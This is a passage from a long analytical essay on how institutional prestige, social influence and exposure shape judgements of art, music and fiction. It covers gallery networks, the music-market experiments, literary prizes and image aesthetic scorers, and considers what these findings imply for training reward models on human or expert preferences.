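where λ is a constant that makes all the equations hold at once. Suppose galleries A and B each send the other ten artists. A also exchanges one artist each way with a smaller gallery, C, and C does the same with a fourth gallery, D. If A's score is 1, then B's is also about 1, C's is about 0.10 and D's is about 0.01. D's link to C is as strong as C's link to A, but it brings in a tenth as much prestige because C has a tenth of A's.

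The formula uses no prices or opinions about art, yet its ranking had a correlation of 0.88 with a ranking based on the sale prices of work by the artists each institution showed. It also agreed well with grades that experts gave to 9,392 institutions. The institutions at the top of the network were closely connected. Artists moved between the Museum of Modern Art and the Guggenheim 33 times as often as they would have at random.

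Fraiberger and colleagues then sorted artists by the average prestige of their first five exhibitions. A high start meant an average in the top 20% of institutions, and a low start meant one in the bottom 40%.

| Outcome | High start | Low start |
|---|---|---|
| Still exhibiting ten years after the fifth show | 39% | 14% |
| Career ended at high-prestige venues | 58.6% | 10.2% |
| Shows outside the home country | 49% | 37% |
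| Average highest gallery price | $193,064 | $40,476 |

Only 0.2% of the artists with a high start ended at the bottom. The career-end figures cover only artists with at least ten exhibitions, and most artists with a low start stopped exhibiting before then, so the 10.2% overstates their chance of reaching the top. The 240 artists who rose from the bottom to the top had shown at a wider variety of places early on. About 70% of their first five exhibitions were at different institutions, against 49% for those who did not rise.

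To see what could produce such careers, the team tried a Markov model, in which an artist's next venue depends only on the present one. An artist at gallery A moves to gallery B with a probability proportional to the number of earlier artists who made that move. In this model, all artists drift towards venues of middling prestige wherever they start, but real artists do not. The team therefore multiplied each probability by a memory factor, which measures how often artists whose past venues had a given average prestige show at a given level of prestige, compared with artists in general. Relative to chance, artists whose past average was near the bottom were 17 times as likely to move next to a low-prestige venue as to a high-prestige one. For artists near the top, the ratio was 42 to 1 in favour of a high-prestige venue.

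With the memory factor added, and starting from only each artist's first five exhibitions, the model produced simulated careers that stayed at high or low prestige much as the real ones had. The model predicts the prestige of the next venue but not which venue it will be. It worked best with a memory of about twelve exhibitions. An artist's earlier galleries therefore help predict the prestige of the next venue, beyond what the present gallery alone can predict.

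### Perhaps the curators were right

That record might carry information about talent. If every curator judged talent perfectly and talent never changed over a career, artists would start at venues that matched their ability and stay there. Past prestige would then predict future prestige extremely well, and the memory factor would be at least as large as in the real data, even though reputation influenced no one.

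The gallery data cannot rule this out because they contain no measure of quality that is independent of the art world. Prices depend on collectors, who watch the same museums as everyone else. The expert grades were based partly on which artists an institution had shown, and they came from Magnus, the company that supplied the data and whose chief executive is one of the paper's authors.

Fraiberger and colleagues assume that talent does not depend on an artist's country of birth, so if early prestige reflected talent alone, it should be spread similarly across countries. Instead, artists in many countries tend to start and finish at low-prestige venues, while those born closer to the centre of the network have a better chance of starting at the top. This is decent indirect evidence that access matters, although countries also differ in how well they train artists before a first exhibition.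 It doesn't show how much of the gap between two painters from the same city comes from talent. Fraiberger and colleagues suggest that prestigious venues might offer some places by lottery, for fairness. A lottery would also help researchers measure the effect of access, because its winners would be no more talented on average than its losers.

### Eight histories for the same songs

Such an experiment is much cheaper with pop songs. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands. Listeners rated each song they played from one to five stars and could then download it.

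The site randomly assigned some listeners to an independent group, which saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest also saw how many times earlier listeners had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero. This produced eight separate histories of the same songs among similar people, whereas a real market produces only one. The researchers measured a song's quality by its downloads in the independent group.

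The team ran the experiment twice. In the first version, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, listeners who saw the counts saw the songs in a column, most popular first, which made other people's choices easier to notice.

Seeing the download counts made success more unequal, as measured by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all songs have equal downloads and approaches 1 when one song has them all. In both versions, all eight worlds had a higher coefficient than the independent group, and inequality was greater in the second version than in the first.

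Success also became harder to predict. For each song, the researchers averaged the difference in its market share between every pair of worlds. These differences were larger than those between random halves of the independent group, and they grew when the songs appeared in order of popularity. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. Salganik and colleagues suggest that experts fail to predict hits because markets "do not simply aggregate pre-existing individual preferences". Even someone who knew everything about the songs and the listeners could not predict which of several similar songs would win.

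### How far a crowd corrects itself

In 2008 Salganik and Watts gave listeners false download counts. In two worlds, once downloads had built up, they reversed the ranking by swapping the counts of the most and least popular songs, then the second most and second least popular, and so on through all 24 pairs. The false counts drew listeners towards the weaker songs, which for a time got more downloads than their quality would have earned.

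This did not last in every case. Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, reanalysed the 20 pairs in which the swap had favoured the worse song and found that the better song gained ground afterwards in every one. The song that the swap had moved from first to last caught up with its rival among later listeners, with 75 downloads to 74 in one world and 99 to 58 in the other.

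Van de Rijt explains when a crowd recovers in this way. An inferior option stays on top only if the next people choose it at least as often as their predecessors did. Suppose that only 15% of people choosing alone would pick option A, but by bad luck 95% of the first group did. If later choosers settle halfway between their own taste and A's share of all choices so far, 55% of the second group pick A. A's overall share falls to 75%, so the third group picks A 45% of the time, and the share keeps falling towards 15%.

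That recovery can be slow. If the example continues with groups of equal size, A still has 43% of all choices after ten groups and 24% after a hundred. Someone who collected the data early would conclude that people were almost evenly split over A, when only about one in seven would choose it unprompted.

Van de Rijt also reanalysed the original music market, splitting the downloads in each world into an earlier and a later half. The correlation between popularity and quality was higher in the later half in 15 of the 16 worlds. In the first version of the experiment, where social influence was weaker, the average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.78, almost exactly what listeners choosing alone would have produced. In the second version, where popular songs came first and influence was stronger, it rose from 0.57 to 0.66, about halfway to the 0.75 that listeners choosing alone would have produced.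 In van de Rijt's own experiment, which used seven choices between pairs of pictures, pieces of music and texts and ran for much longer, the option people preferred when choosing alone won every time.

These results weaken the idea that an early accident can fix a reputation permanently. They do less to defend reputations made by galleries, because Van de Rijt limits the argument to settings in which people can still find the unpopular option. He names limited shelf space and uneven media attention as conditions under which it would fail. Listeners could scroll to a song at the bottom of the list, but later viewers can't rediscover a painter who stopped exhibiting after a few shows in minor galleries unless somebody kept the paintings.

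In all these experiments, "quality" means popularity among people who choose without seeing other people's choices. When a crowd corrects itself, it returns to what its members like when they choose alone. A music critic might think their taste is poor, and the experiments can't show whether the critic is right.

### Seeing more of a picture

Even when people judge for themselves, they tend to like things more simply because they have met them before, whether or not they remember doing so. Psychologists have long known of this mere-exposure effect. James Cutting, a psychologist at Cornell University, tested whether it helps to maintain the Impressionist canon. Part of that canon goes back to Gustave Caillebotte, a rich painter who bought his friends' pictures, helped pay for several of their exhibitions and left his collection to the French state.

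Cutting (2003) counted how often paintings appeared in books and asked people which of two paintings they preferred. Adults tended to prefer the one that books reproduced more often. Their preferences were unrelated to whether they recognised a painting, or to how complex or typical it seemed. Children's preferences showed no link to the book counts, which suggests that the frequently reproduced paintings were not simply more appealing at first sight.

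But books may reproduce better paintings more often, and adults may be better than children at recognizing that quality. Cutting's classroom experiment addresses this more directly because he controlled what people saw. During a lecture course, he showed students paintings for two seconds at a time and showed the lesser-known ones more often. By the end of the course, the usual preference for the famous paintings had disappeared.

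A later experiment, reported in *Mere Exposure to Bad Art* (2013), points the other way. Meskin, Moore and colleagues suspected that exposure might work differently on bad art, so they repeatedly showed people landscapes by John Everett Millais, a respected Victorian painter, and Thomas Kinkade, an American whose paintings of glowing cottages sold widely but whom critics despised. According to the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it*, people liked the Kinkades less after more exposure and the Millais paintings more. The team concluded that quality as well as familiarity affects what people like.

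This is weaker evidence than it may appear, because one painter stood for good art and another for bad. Some other difference between them could explain the result, such as Kinkade's pictures being more alike and therefore more tiresome. In *Bad Art*, Meskin writes cautiously that exposure to bad art "may decrease liking for it". The choice of examples also relied on the critics' verdict, which the experiment might otherwise have tested. When Meskin and colleagues looked for bad paintings for a follow-up, they considered Armen Eloyan's work but found after a while that they had begun to like it. They dropped it because they thought truly bad paintings should have had the opposite effect. An experiment that selects bad art this way is almost certain to find that people like bad art less as they see more of it. This problem affects the follow-up, not the published result for Kinkade.

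The two sets of results can both be true. The paintings Cutting used were all by Impressionists or painters close to them, and among works of roughly similar merit, familiarity could easily decide which one a person prefers. Kinkade's pictures may be too poor for familiarity to help. If so, repeated viewing does some of what Hume expected practice to do for a critic.

A wine tasting that van de Rijt reanalysed fits this explanation. The experimenters gave tasters three glasses of the same wine, one of them spoiled with vinegar, and showed them fake scores supposedly from four earlier tasters. Between the two unspoiled glasses, 66% of tasters preferred the one with the higher scores. Only 17% preferred the spoiled glass to an unspoiled one with lower scores. Other people's opinions had much more effect when the wines were actually the same.

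### What raters bring with them

Raters who compare chatbot answers or images usually work alone and can't see how others have voted, so a preference dataset resembles the independent group in the music market. Keeping raters apart is a sensible precaution. Suppose two songs are equally good and listeners choosing alone would split evenly, but luck typically moves the split in any one world by ten percentage points. A reward model fitted to a world where the first song won 60% of the choices would learn a score gap of +0.41, and one fitted to a world where the second song won 60% would learn −0.41. Ten thousand choices from one world would estimate that world's split to within about half a point, but they would estimate what people prefer unaided no better than 25 choices from listeners choosing alone.

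Hiding other raters' votes removes only their influence during the task. Salganik and colleagues say that their measure of quality reflects the population's existing preferences as well as the songs themselves. Cutting's students also made their final choices for themselves, but those choices still depended on which slides a lecturer had shown them. Even raters who have never visited a museum have seen, on posters and in schoolbooks, the paintings that museums made famous.

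To the extent that museums and critics have shaped general taste, a reward model fitted to ordinary people's choices will learn some of the verdicts of those museums and critics, even if no label mentions an institution. It will do best on old, widely reproduced verdicts and worst on those that have reached only specialists, such as a recent decision to exhibit an unknown painter.

The same dependence undermines the idea that institutional worth is the sum of individual preferences. That idea requires people to have preferences before the institution acts, and in art they only partly do. If museums had promoted other Impressionists, many of today's raters would probably prefer different pictures, and the same method of fitting a reward model to their choices would have produced different scores. Researchers could not detect this from the choices alone, because the dataset only covers what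 happened in actual history.

If curators helped to form the public's taste, agreement between a reward model's scores and the prestige of the museums that own the paintings is weaker evidence than it looks that the public and the curators independently recognised the same merit. Agreement between raters who grew up with different canons would count for more, because those raters come closest to the separate worlds of the music market. To measure this, developers would have to record something about what each rater had seen before.

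Generators may add to the problem. If training favours a style that raters already like slightly more, people will see more of it, and some will come to like it for that reason before the next round of comparisons. Cutting's results suggest that this could happen with styles of similar merit. The Kinkade result suggests that people would eventually tire of a bad style, provided they still had something else to look at.

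## Fiction judged by prize juries, trained writers and general readers

Literary prizes make it easy to track how the public responds to an institution's verdict, because the jury announces its choice on a known day and readers rate the book online both before and after. A winner's ratings tend to fall after the announcement, whereas they would rise if readers simply adopted the jury's opinion.

### Why prizewinners lose stars

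Balázs Kovács and Amanda Sharkey compared 32 books that had won a major award, such as the Booker Prize or the National Book Award, with 32 shortlisted books that had lost. All 64 were published between 2007 and 2011, according to University of Chicago Magazine's *Reading into reviews*. The researchers used thousands of reader reviews from Goodreads, where people rate books from one to five stars, Chicago Booth Review (2014) reported. Over the two years after the award, the winners' average rating fell by about a quarter of a star while the runners-up kept theirs, the newspaper Dawn reported.

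Kovács and Sharkey suspected the prize had changed who was reading. To check, they used each reader's past ratings of books in the same genre to predict how that reader would rate the new one. Before the award, future winners and losers had equal predicted ratings. Afterwards the winners' predicted ratings were lower, which means the prize had brought in people who don't usually like that kind of book. Some readers may also have marked a book down because it had become fashionable. Once the researchers allowed for the change in tastes and the rise in popularity, the negative effect of winning disappeared.

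Suppose 1,000 readers who enjoy a certain kind of novel give both finalists for a prize an average of 4.0 stars. One wins, and the prize brings it 2,000 new readers who give it an average of 3.6, so its overall average drops to 3.73. The new readers might have given the runner-up 3.6 as well, but they never read it, so it stays at 4.0. A reward model trained to score the higher-rated book above the other would learn to favor the runner-up's prose, although nobody in the example liked it better. The error arises because the jury's verdict changed who rated the winner, and the audience is hidden context, missing from the model's training data.

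A developer could fix this by having the same people read both books, as a proper pairwise comparison requires, or by adjusting for readers' tastes as Kovács and Sharkey did. The scores would then measure how much a given group of readers likes each book, but still not what the jury was judging.

### The Goncourt and its student jury

The Goncourt, France's most prestigious literary prize, allows a cleaner test because its ten jurors vote in rounds and keep records. Lagios and Méon (2021), in *Experts, Information, Reviews, and Coordination*, used the votes to compare books that narrowly won with books that narrowly lost. A book's sales should rise smoothly with the number of jurors who like it, so if sales jump at exactly the number of votes needed to win, the prize itself probably caused the jump. Among 220 books nominated between 2004 and 2018, they found that winning raised sales by about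 350%, or 260,000 copies. Books already selling very well gained little.

They then used software to classify the books' reviews on Amazon's French site as positive, neutral or negative. Winners and losers had similar reviews before the prize, but afterwards a review of the winner was about 14 percentage points more likely to be negative.

Lagios and Méon think buyers trusted the jury, then discovered they didn't share its taste. But the prize may instead have raised expectations that no novel could meet. To test this, they looked at the Goncourt des Lycéens, which about 2,000 high-school students award from the same initial list of books. If raised expectations were the problem, this prize should also have led to worse reviews. It increased sales but had no detectable effect on what reviewers thought of the books.

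This favours the explanation from taste, but not decisively, because the students' prize is less famous and may raise expectations less, and each prize has only one winner a year. Lagios and Méon also found that the Goncourt hurt a book's reviews less when many earlier reviews were available. They take this as a sign that reviews help people avoid books they won't like, but reviews could equally lower expectations.

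A reward model fitted to these reviews would lower the scores of the expert jury's choices but not the students'. That may suit a developer who wants to please the general public, but it is little evidence of whether the ten jurors were wrong, since the reviewers' taste differs from theirs. On the evidential reading, the jurors may have recognised merits that new readers missed, or they may merely have had unusual taste, and the reviews would be the same in either case.

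The Goncourt jury's announcement creates a benefit for readers that isn't in the winning novel's text. People like to read what others are reading so that they can talk about it, and they can expect others to read the winner. A novel that half a reader's friends are reading offers conversations that an equally good but less widely read novel doesn't. Lagios and Méon found that some of the increase in sales after the prize came through word of mouth, which they measured by the number of reviews, whether favourable or not.

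### Classics with ordinary ratings

*Measuring Literary Quality* (Feldkamp, Bizzoni and colleagues, 2024) compared 14 measures of literary standing for more than 9,000 novels published in the United States between 1880 and 2000. The measures included expert choices, such as college reading lists and the Norton anthologies that many English students use, and public opinion, such as Goodreads ratings.

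| Group of novels | Average Goodreads rating |
|---|---|
| Authors with romance awards | 4.09 |
| Authors on users' list of the century's best books | 4.04 |
| Pulitzer Prize winners and finalists | 3.91 |
| National Book Award winners and finalists | 3.83 |
| Authors on college English reading lists | 3.78 |
| All novels in the collection | 3.75 |
| Authors in the Norton anthologies | 3.74 |

Books that juries honoured have above-average ratings here, which is compatible with Kovács and Sharkey's result because winners' ratings fall from a high starting point. Authors taught at universities are rated no higher than the rest. This may be partly an artefact of how Feldkamp and colleagues selected novels. They counted only the honoured titles for the Pulitzer, but for the Norton anthologies they counted every novel in the collection by an included author, even minor ones that nobody assigns.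 Even so, a writing model trained on these averages would learn to imitate prizewinning romance more than the novels taught at universities.

Goodreads users also appear to know what experts value, since the list of classics they compiled overlaps heavily with reading lists and anthologies. Feldkamp and colleagues also cite a survey of Dutch readers, who agreed more about how literary a novel was than about how enjoyable it was. So people can give two different judgements of one book, and the label a developer gets depends on which question the raters answer. This supports Coyne's advice to collect the two separately. But some of those readers may be repeating what they learned at school, which wouldn't help them judge a new, anonymous story.

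Average ratings also hide disagreement. Aarhus University's *The book only gets 3 stars, but is considered great literature* describes a later study by Feldkamp and colleagues of just over 2,000 novels with middling ratings on Goodreads. About 30% of them count as important by some other standard, such as use in teaching. Disagreement about these books, which include *Ulysses* and *Lolita*, grew with the number of people who had rated them, but this wasn't true of the less important ones.

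A likely reason is that fame attracts readers who would never otherwise have picked up the book, as Kovács and Sharkey found that prizes do. Whatever the cause, fitting a spread of scores, as Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed, would at least distinguish a novel that everyone finds passable from one that some people love and others can't finish.

### Twenty-eight trained writers and 516 general readers

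Online ratings mix the effects of a text with the effects of its reputation. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) removed the effects of reputation by hiding who had written each passage. The study recruited 28 writers from leading American graduate (MFA) programmes in creative writing. Between them, they imitated the styles of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. Three AI models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, received the same instructions, which included 20 sample excerpts and an outline of the passage's content.

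Readers then saw a human passage next to an AI passage, without labels, and chose the one they thought was better written. In a separate task, they also saw the original author's passage and chose the closer imitation. The readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated people recruited online. Together they made 10,920 comparisons.

The results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance it happens divided by the chance it doesn't. If readers choose the AI passage 75% of the time, the odds of choosing it are 0.75 / 0.25 = 3, and the odds of choosing the human passage are 0.25 / 0.75 = 1/3. The odds ratio is the first divided by the second, which is 9. A value of 1 means no preference, and a value below 1 means readers prefer the human passage.

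The two odds are inverses of each other, so this odds ratio is the square of the ordinary odds and looks more extreme than the underlying percentages. A ratio of 0.13 means that readers chose the AI passage about 27% of the time. The gap between Bradley-Terry scores is half the natural logarithm of the odds ratio. The figures below are for the question of which passage was better written.

| AI passages | Readers | Odds ratio | Share choosing AI | Score gap, AI minus human | Kappa |
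|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | Trained writers | 0.13 | 27% | −1.02 | 0.41 |
| Prompted only | General readers | 1.82 | 57% | +0.30 | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuned on the author | Trained writers | 1.87 | 58% | +0.31 | 0.67 |
| Fine-tuned on the author | General readers | 5.42 | 70% | +0.85 | 0.12 |

With prompting alone, general readers preferred the AI passages, while trained writers strongly preferred the human ones. General readers supplied 2,850 of the 3,300 judgements of quality in this condition, so a reward model fitted to all of them would favour the AI passages, which received about 53% of the choices. The trained writers' preference would barely affect the result.

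The general readers also hardly agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.08, close to chance), although as a group they clearly leaned towards AI. One general reader's opinion of a passage is therefore a poor guide to another's. A reward model could learn the group's lean from such data fairly quickly, but it would need many readers per passage to rank individual passages well.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) analysed the reasons that trained writers and 131 general readers gave for their choices. The general readers mostly mentioned flow, clarity and whether a passage was easy to follow. The trained writers wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax, and about how such details served the meaning. The general readers were therefore applying a different standard, not just applying the writers' standard less well.

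According to the same paper, experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of cases under plain prompting, but the odds ratio implies 73%. The higher figure may count majority choices rather than individual votes. If three readers each independently choose the human passage 73% of the time, at least two of them will choose it about 82% of the time. Developers who replace raters' votes with the majority choice make a preference look stronger in the same way.

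### What changed after fine-tuning

The lower half of the table comes from a second set of AI passages. Chakrabarty and colleagues bought the complete works of 30 living authors and trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on each. They cut the books into short excerpts, had a model describe each one's content, and trained that author's copy to turn the descriptions back into the author's own words. They left out the excerpts that the human writers had imitated. For the typical author, training the model and generating a novel's length of raw text cost $81. This time the trained writers also preferred the AI passages, though by a smaller margin than the general readers did.

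At least in short passages, much of what trained writers look for is in the text, and a machine can learn to produce it. The readers didn't know where the passages came from, so provenance can't explain their choices. This fits the evidential reading.

GPT-4o learned those features by predicting the sentences of 50 authors, without a reward model or any comparisons. Five doctoral students in English literature chose the authors, whom prize juries, critics and publishers had already picked out. The institutions' judgement therefore entered the system through the choice of training texts. A developer who wants to use that judgement may do better by selecting training texts than by collecting preferences from raters.

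The passages in the first condition weren't perfectly anonymous either. A program that detects AI writing flagged 97% of the prompted passages and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. In the prompted condition, trained writers chose a passage less often the more machine-like the program rated it. They may have disliked the clichés in these passages, or they may have recognised the passages as machine-written and voted against them for that reason, in which case the style revealed the provenance and the provenance influenced their choices. Clichés explained about 16% of the link between detectability and the writers' choices before fine-tuning and almost none afterwards. General readers didn't penalise machine-like passages in either condition.

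In the quality comparison, readers chose between imitations of authors such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, one by an AI and one by a young writer paid $75, and did not see the authors' own work. A writer with a distinctive voice may be mediocre at imitating others. The fine-tuned condition also used only 30 AI passages, one per author, and readers can't judge from 450 words whether a plot holds together or an ending works.

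### A degree is not a jury

Chakrabarty and colleagues make a reasonable case for using the 28 writers to represent a critical community. Seventeen of the 20 young novelists that *The New Yorker* singled out in 2010 had an MFA, and some of the 28 have since become editors of literary magazines or signed with major publishers. But all 28 were between 25 and 35, lived in the United States and came from a handful of similar programmes. Their agreement rose from a kappa of 0.41 to 0.67 after fine-tuning, which might partly reflect what those programmes teach.

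The trained writers in the experiment, who may one day sit on prize juries, also judged alone and gave their first reactions. A prize jury reads whole books over several months, argues about them and may change its criteria along the way. A critical tradition does something similar over decades. The writers' reactions are evidence about trained taste, but the same people might have reached a different verdict together.

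Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers after telling them they had preferred AI passages. Many lost confidence in their own judgement. Some came to see the point of writing as the process and intention behind it rather than the quality of the prose. Lessing similarly argued that van Meegeren's forged painting lacked an achievement even though it looked as good as ever.

This may reflect resentment, since the writers had just lost a contest and their livelihoods were at stake. It may also reflect a value they hadn't noticed before. People often discover what they value only when it is missing from something that usually includes it, and until recently nobody could write well without intending anything, so writers had no reason to separate skill from intention. An experiment could help decide between these explanations by attaching true and false authorship labels to the same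 passages at random and measuring how much the labels change readers' choices. Chakrabarty and colleagues say their own study can't show whether readers would still prefer the AI passages if they knew who had written them.

### Ranking one AI story above another

To train a writing model, a reward model has to choose between two competent stories by the same generator, which is a finer distinction than the one between human and machine writing. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) introduces *WritingPreferenceBench*, which tests this with 1,800 pairs of texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. Twenty AI models wrote the texts, which range from poems to advertising copy. The researchers removed texts with serious grammatical or factual errors. Eleven annotators with eight hours of training then scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 3 meant creative and fit to publish. A pair entered the test if at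 least two of three annotators agreed on the better text and the scores differed by at least one point.

A reward model is right about a pair when it scores the annotators' choice higher. Four ordinary reward models, which output only a score, were right 52.7% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Three others wrote an assessment before deciding.

| Reward model | English | Chinese |
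|---|---|---|
| Average of four score-only models | 52.3% | 53.1% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B, with reasoning | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B, with reasoning | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, with reasoning | 81.8% | 73.3% |

*Beyond Correctness* concludes that judging creative writing may require explicit reasoning. The table supports this only weakly. One reasoning model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, did very well, but another of the same size and design, built on a different base model, did little better than the score-only models. The best score-only model reached 62.6% in English, matching the larger of the two weaker reasoning models. The comparison doesn't show why RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B did so well.

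Two score-only models have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres and the same English average, which looks like a copying error, and one of the two was built for mathematics. Excluding the mathematics model and the other model's English scores raises the score-only average to 54.9%, so the main finding still holds. The paper's text gives the best Chinese result as 64.5%, but its table gives 73.3%. The large differences in accuracy between genres, which the paper treats as a basic flaw in the models, are partly due to small samples. Nearly all the scores for Chinese poetry are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests about eleven pairs, so a single pair could change a model's accuracy by nine points.

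General-purpose language models did no better as judges, averaging 53.9%. Newer ones have improved only slightly. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, gave several models a sample of the pairs in both orders, to cancel out any bias toward the text shown first. GPT-5.2 agreed with the annotators 52.7% of the time, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 58.4%, GLM-5.1 59.1% and Qwen3-32B 63.9%. A written list of criteria raised GPT-5.2's agreement by about five points, but made no difference to the other models or slightly lowered theirs. Stronger models have come out since, so these scores don't show how well the best current model would do.

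It is unclear how high a perfect judge could score. The annotators worked from one rubric after one course of training, and a pair could enter the test even if one of its three annotators dissented. An experienced editor might well disagree with a fifth of their choices. A model with 81.8% accuracy has therefore learned this group's standard, which two writing instructors set for machine-written text in 51 categories. The result is still encouraging for the wider question, because it suggests that a model can learn a taught standard even after the researchers have removed the obvious errors.

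### Upvotes, machine votes and edits

People who train models to write stories usually can't afford trained judges. LitBench, a large dataset, takes its labels from Reddit, a discussion site where users post stories and vote on them. *StoryAlign* (2026) reports that LitBench has 43,827 pairs and says it laid the foundation for reward models of this kind. Reddit voters can see how many votes a story already has, so their votes resemble the choices in the music market's eight worlds more than those of its independent group, and a story's early luck can affect its label.

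Work from the end of 2026 still relies on Reddit votes. *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) trains a reward model to predict which of two stories Reddit users would upvote, then uses it to measure whether a modified language model has become more creative. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) uses a model trained on Reddit votes as its reference judge, but expressly does not claim that this judge measures writing quality in general. That caution is right, because a higher win rate with such a judge shows only that stories have come closer to what one online community rewards.

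*Rewarding Creativity* (2026) takes most of its labels from other language models. Several strong models vote on each pair of stories, and only pairs with high agreement stay in the training data. Filtering by agreement removes noise when judges make independent mistakes. But if the models share a bias, perhaps toward the smooth and explicit prose that general readers preferred in the MFA experiment, filtering removes the pairs that would have revealed it. Readers and institutions influence these labels only through what the models learned in their own training.

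When an expert revises a draft, the revision is presumably better than the original, so each edit provides a comparison without anyone having to vote. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) trained reward models on such edits and reached 74% accuracy on its own benchmark, and nine professional writers confirmed that the models' preferences made sense. The models mainly learned to spot the typical faults of AI prose. According to the paper, text improved with their help was still nowhere near expert quality, which is understandable, since removing faults doesn't make a dull story interesting.

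### Predicting prestige from word counts

Literary historians have tried to predict from the text alone which books an institution will take seriously. For *The Longue Durée of Literary Prestige*, Underwood and Sellers collected two groups of English-language poetry volumes from 1820 to 1919. The first had been reviewed in prominent periodicals, and the second was a random selection from a large digital library, mostly by obscure authors. An earlier version of the study, *How Quickly Do Literary Standards Change?*, reports that the reviewed group contained 360 volumes and that the model used only word frequencies, with no information about the author or publisher.

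The model distinguished reviewed poetry from other poetry with about 79% accuracy, and a model trained on any one quarter of the century did almost as well on the other three. Much of what separated reviewed poetry from the rest therefore stayed the same, although poets and critics of the period believed that taste was changing all the time. Underwood also found no widening gap between popular and prestigious writing towards 1900, though he had expected one and most literary historians describe one. In France, Barré (2023), in *Operationalizing Canonicity*, predicted which novels belong to the canon with 70% to 74% accuracy, using a definition of the canon that gives schools a large role.

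These results show that institutional traces are associated with stable features of the text that a reward model could learn, but not that the institutions were responding to merit. Word frequencies reflect an author's education and subject matter as well as skill, and editors may have preferred to review authors of their own class. A review also indicates attention more than approval, since a harsh review counts as much as a favorable one.

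Telling a reviewed poet from a random one is also easier than a jury's task. It is like telling a shortlisted novel from an average submission, while a jury has to choose between shortlisted novels. In Kovács and Sharkey's data, future winners and losers had the same predicted ratings until the announcement. A model could reach 79% at identifying reviewed poets and do no better than chance at picking winners from a shortlist. If a developer used the prestige model to train a generator, the generator would learn to use the favoured words, which obscure poets could also have used.

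Some of what institutions reward can't be found in a single text. *Locating the Leading Edge of Cultural Change* (Griebel, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) used three measures of textual similarity to study fiction, literary studies and economics. In every case, the language of works by highly cited authors and by younger authors anticipated how other writers' language would change.

Whether a book is ahead in this way depends on the books that come after it. Two novels could seem equally strange when they appear, and only one of them might turn out to have shown others how to write. A reward model given the date of each novel and a sample of what others were publishing might make a fair guess about which one will matter. But the guess would be a forecast about other writers, and nobody could check it against a label until those writers had written their books.

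## Image reward models applied to museum art

Museums have already judged hundreds of thousands of pictures, so researchers can check whether an image-scoring model's ratings match those judgments. Two teams have done this with the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor and HPSv3, which developers use to select training images and steer image generators.

### Who supplied the ratings

The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor estimates how much people would like an image on a scale from 1 to 10. Christoph Schuhmann, a German schoolteacher, built it in 2022, a year after he founded the non-profit LAION to publish open AI datasets. A model called CLIP turns the image into a list of numbers, and a small network converts the list into a score. Schuhmann fitted the network to ratings of single images rather than pairwise comparisons, so the predictor isn't strictly a reward model, but developers use its scores in much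 the same way.

Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced the ratings to three collections.

| Images | Number | Raters | Median ratings per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs from an online contest site | 255,530 | Members of the site | 201 |
| AI-generated images | 146,372 | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1 |
| Web images, chosen for the text and logos in them | 26,730 | 18 AI enthusiasts | 1 |

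The 50 most active of the 294 enthusiasts supplied 87% of the ratings. Schuhmann chose the network's design by looking at its results, and chose the mix of collections according to what he called his "subjective taste".

*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents a true reward model, fitted to about 1.5 million pairs of images, with each pair made from the same written prompt. The model scores an image together with its prompt, and most scores fall between 0 and 15. Hired annotators, mostly aged 18 to 40, made many of the choices between images. They included students, freelancers, teachers, engineers and some artists. In the paper's two examples, annotators took an average of about six and ten seconds per choice.

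### Filtering and steering

Developers can use a score to discard low-scoring images before they train a generator. LAION ran its predictor over a collection of web images with English captions and published the roughly 1.2 billion that scored at least 4.5. Stability AI trained the first versions of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on this set. A stricter version, with a threshold of 6.5, contains about 625,000 images. Researchers often fine-tune generators on it, and some count a generated image as good if it scores at least 6.5.

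A score can also guide an existing generator. In Ma and colleagues' method, four generators each produce images for a prompt, and the one with the highest average HPSv3 score is selected. That generator then produces a batch of images, and the best one, mixed with random noise, becomes the starting point for the next batch. Over four rounds, the average score rose from 11.59 to 12.84. Other developers use reinforcement learning. DanceFlux, for example, is a version of the Flux generator trained to earn higher scores from HPSv3's predecessor and from CLIP.

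### Hokusai passes, Picasso doesn't

Taylor and colleagues ran the LAION predictor on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York and 81,444 from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia whose images are mostly of modern Western art.

| Department | Median score | Images at 6.5 or above | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 5.73 | 35 | 2,289 |
| Photographs | 5.40 | 15 | 6,685 |
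| Drawings and Prints | 5.06 | 13 | 60,889 |
| Asian Art | 4.93 | 60 | 30,597 |
| The American Wing | 4.86 | 49 | 12,292 |
| Modern and Contemporary Art | 4.73 | 1 | 865 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 4.72 | 1 | 37,709 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 4.71 | 0 | 6,191 |
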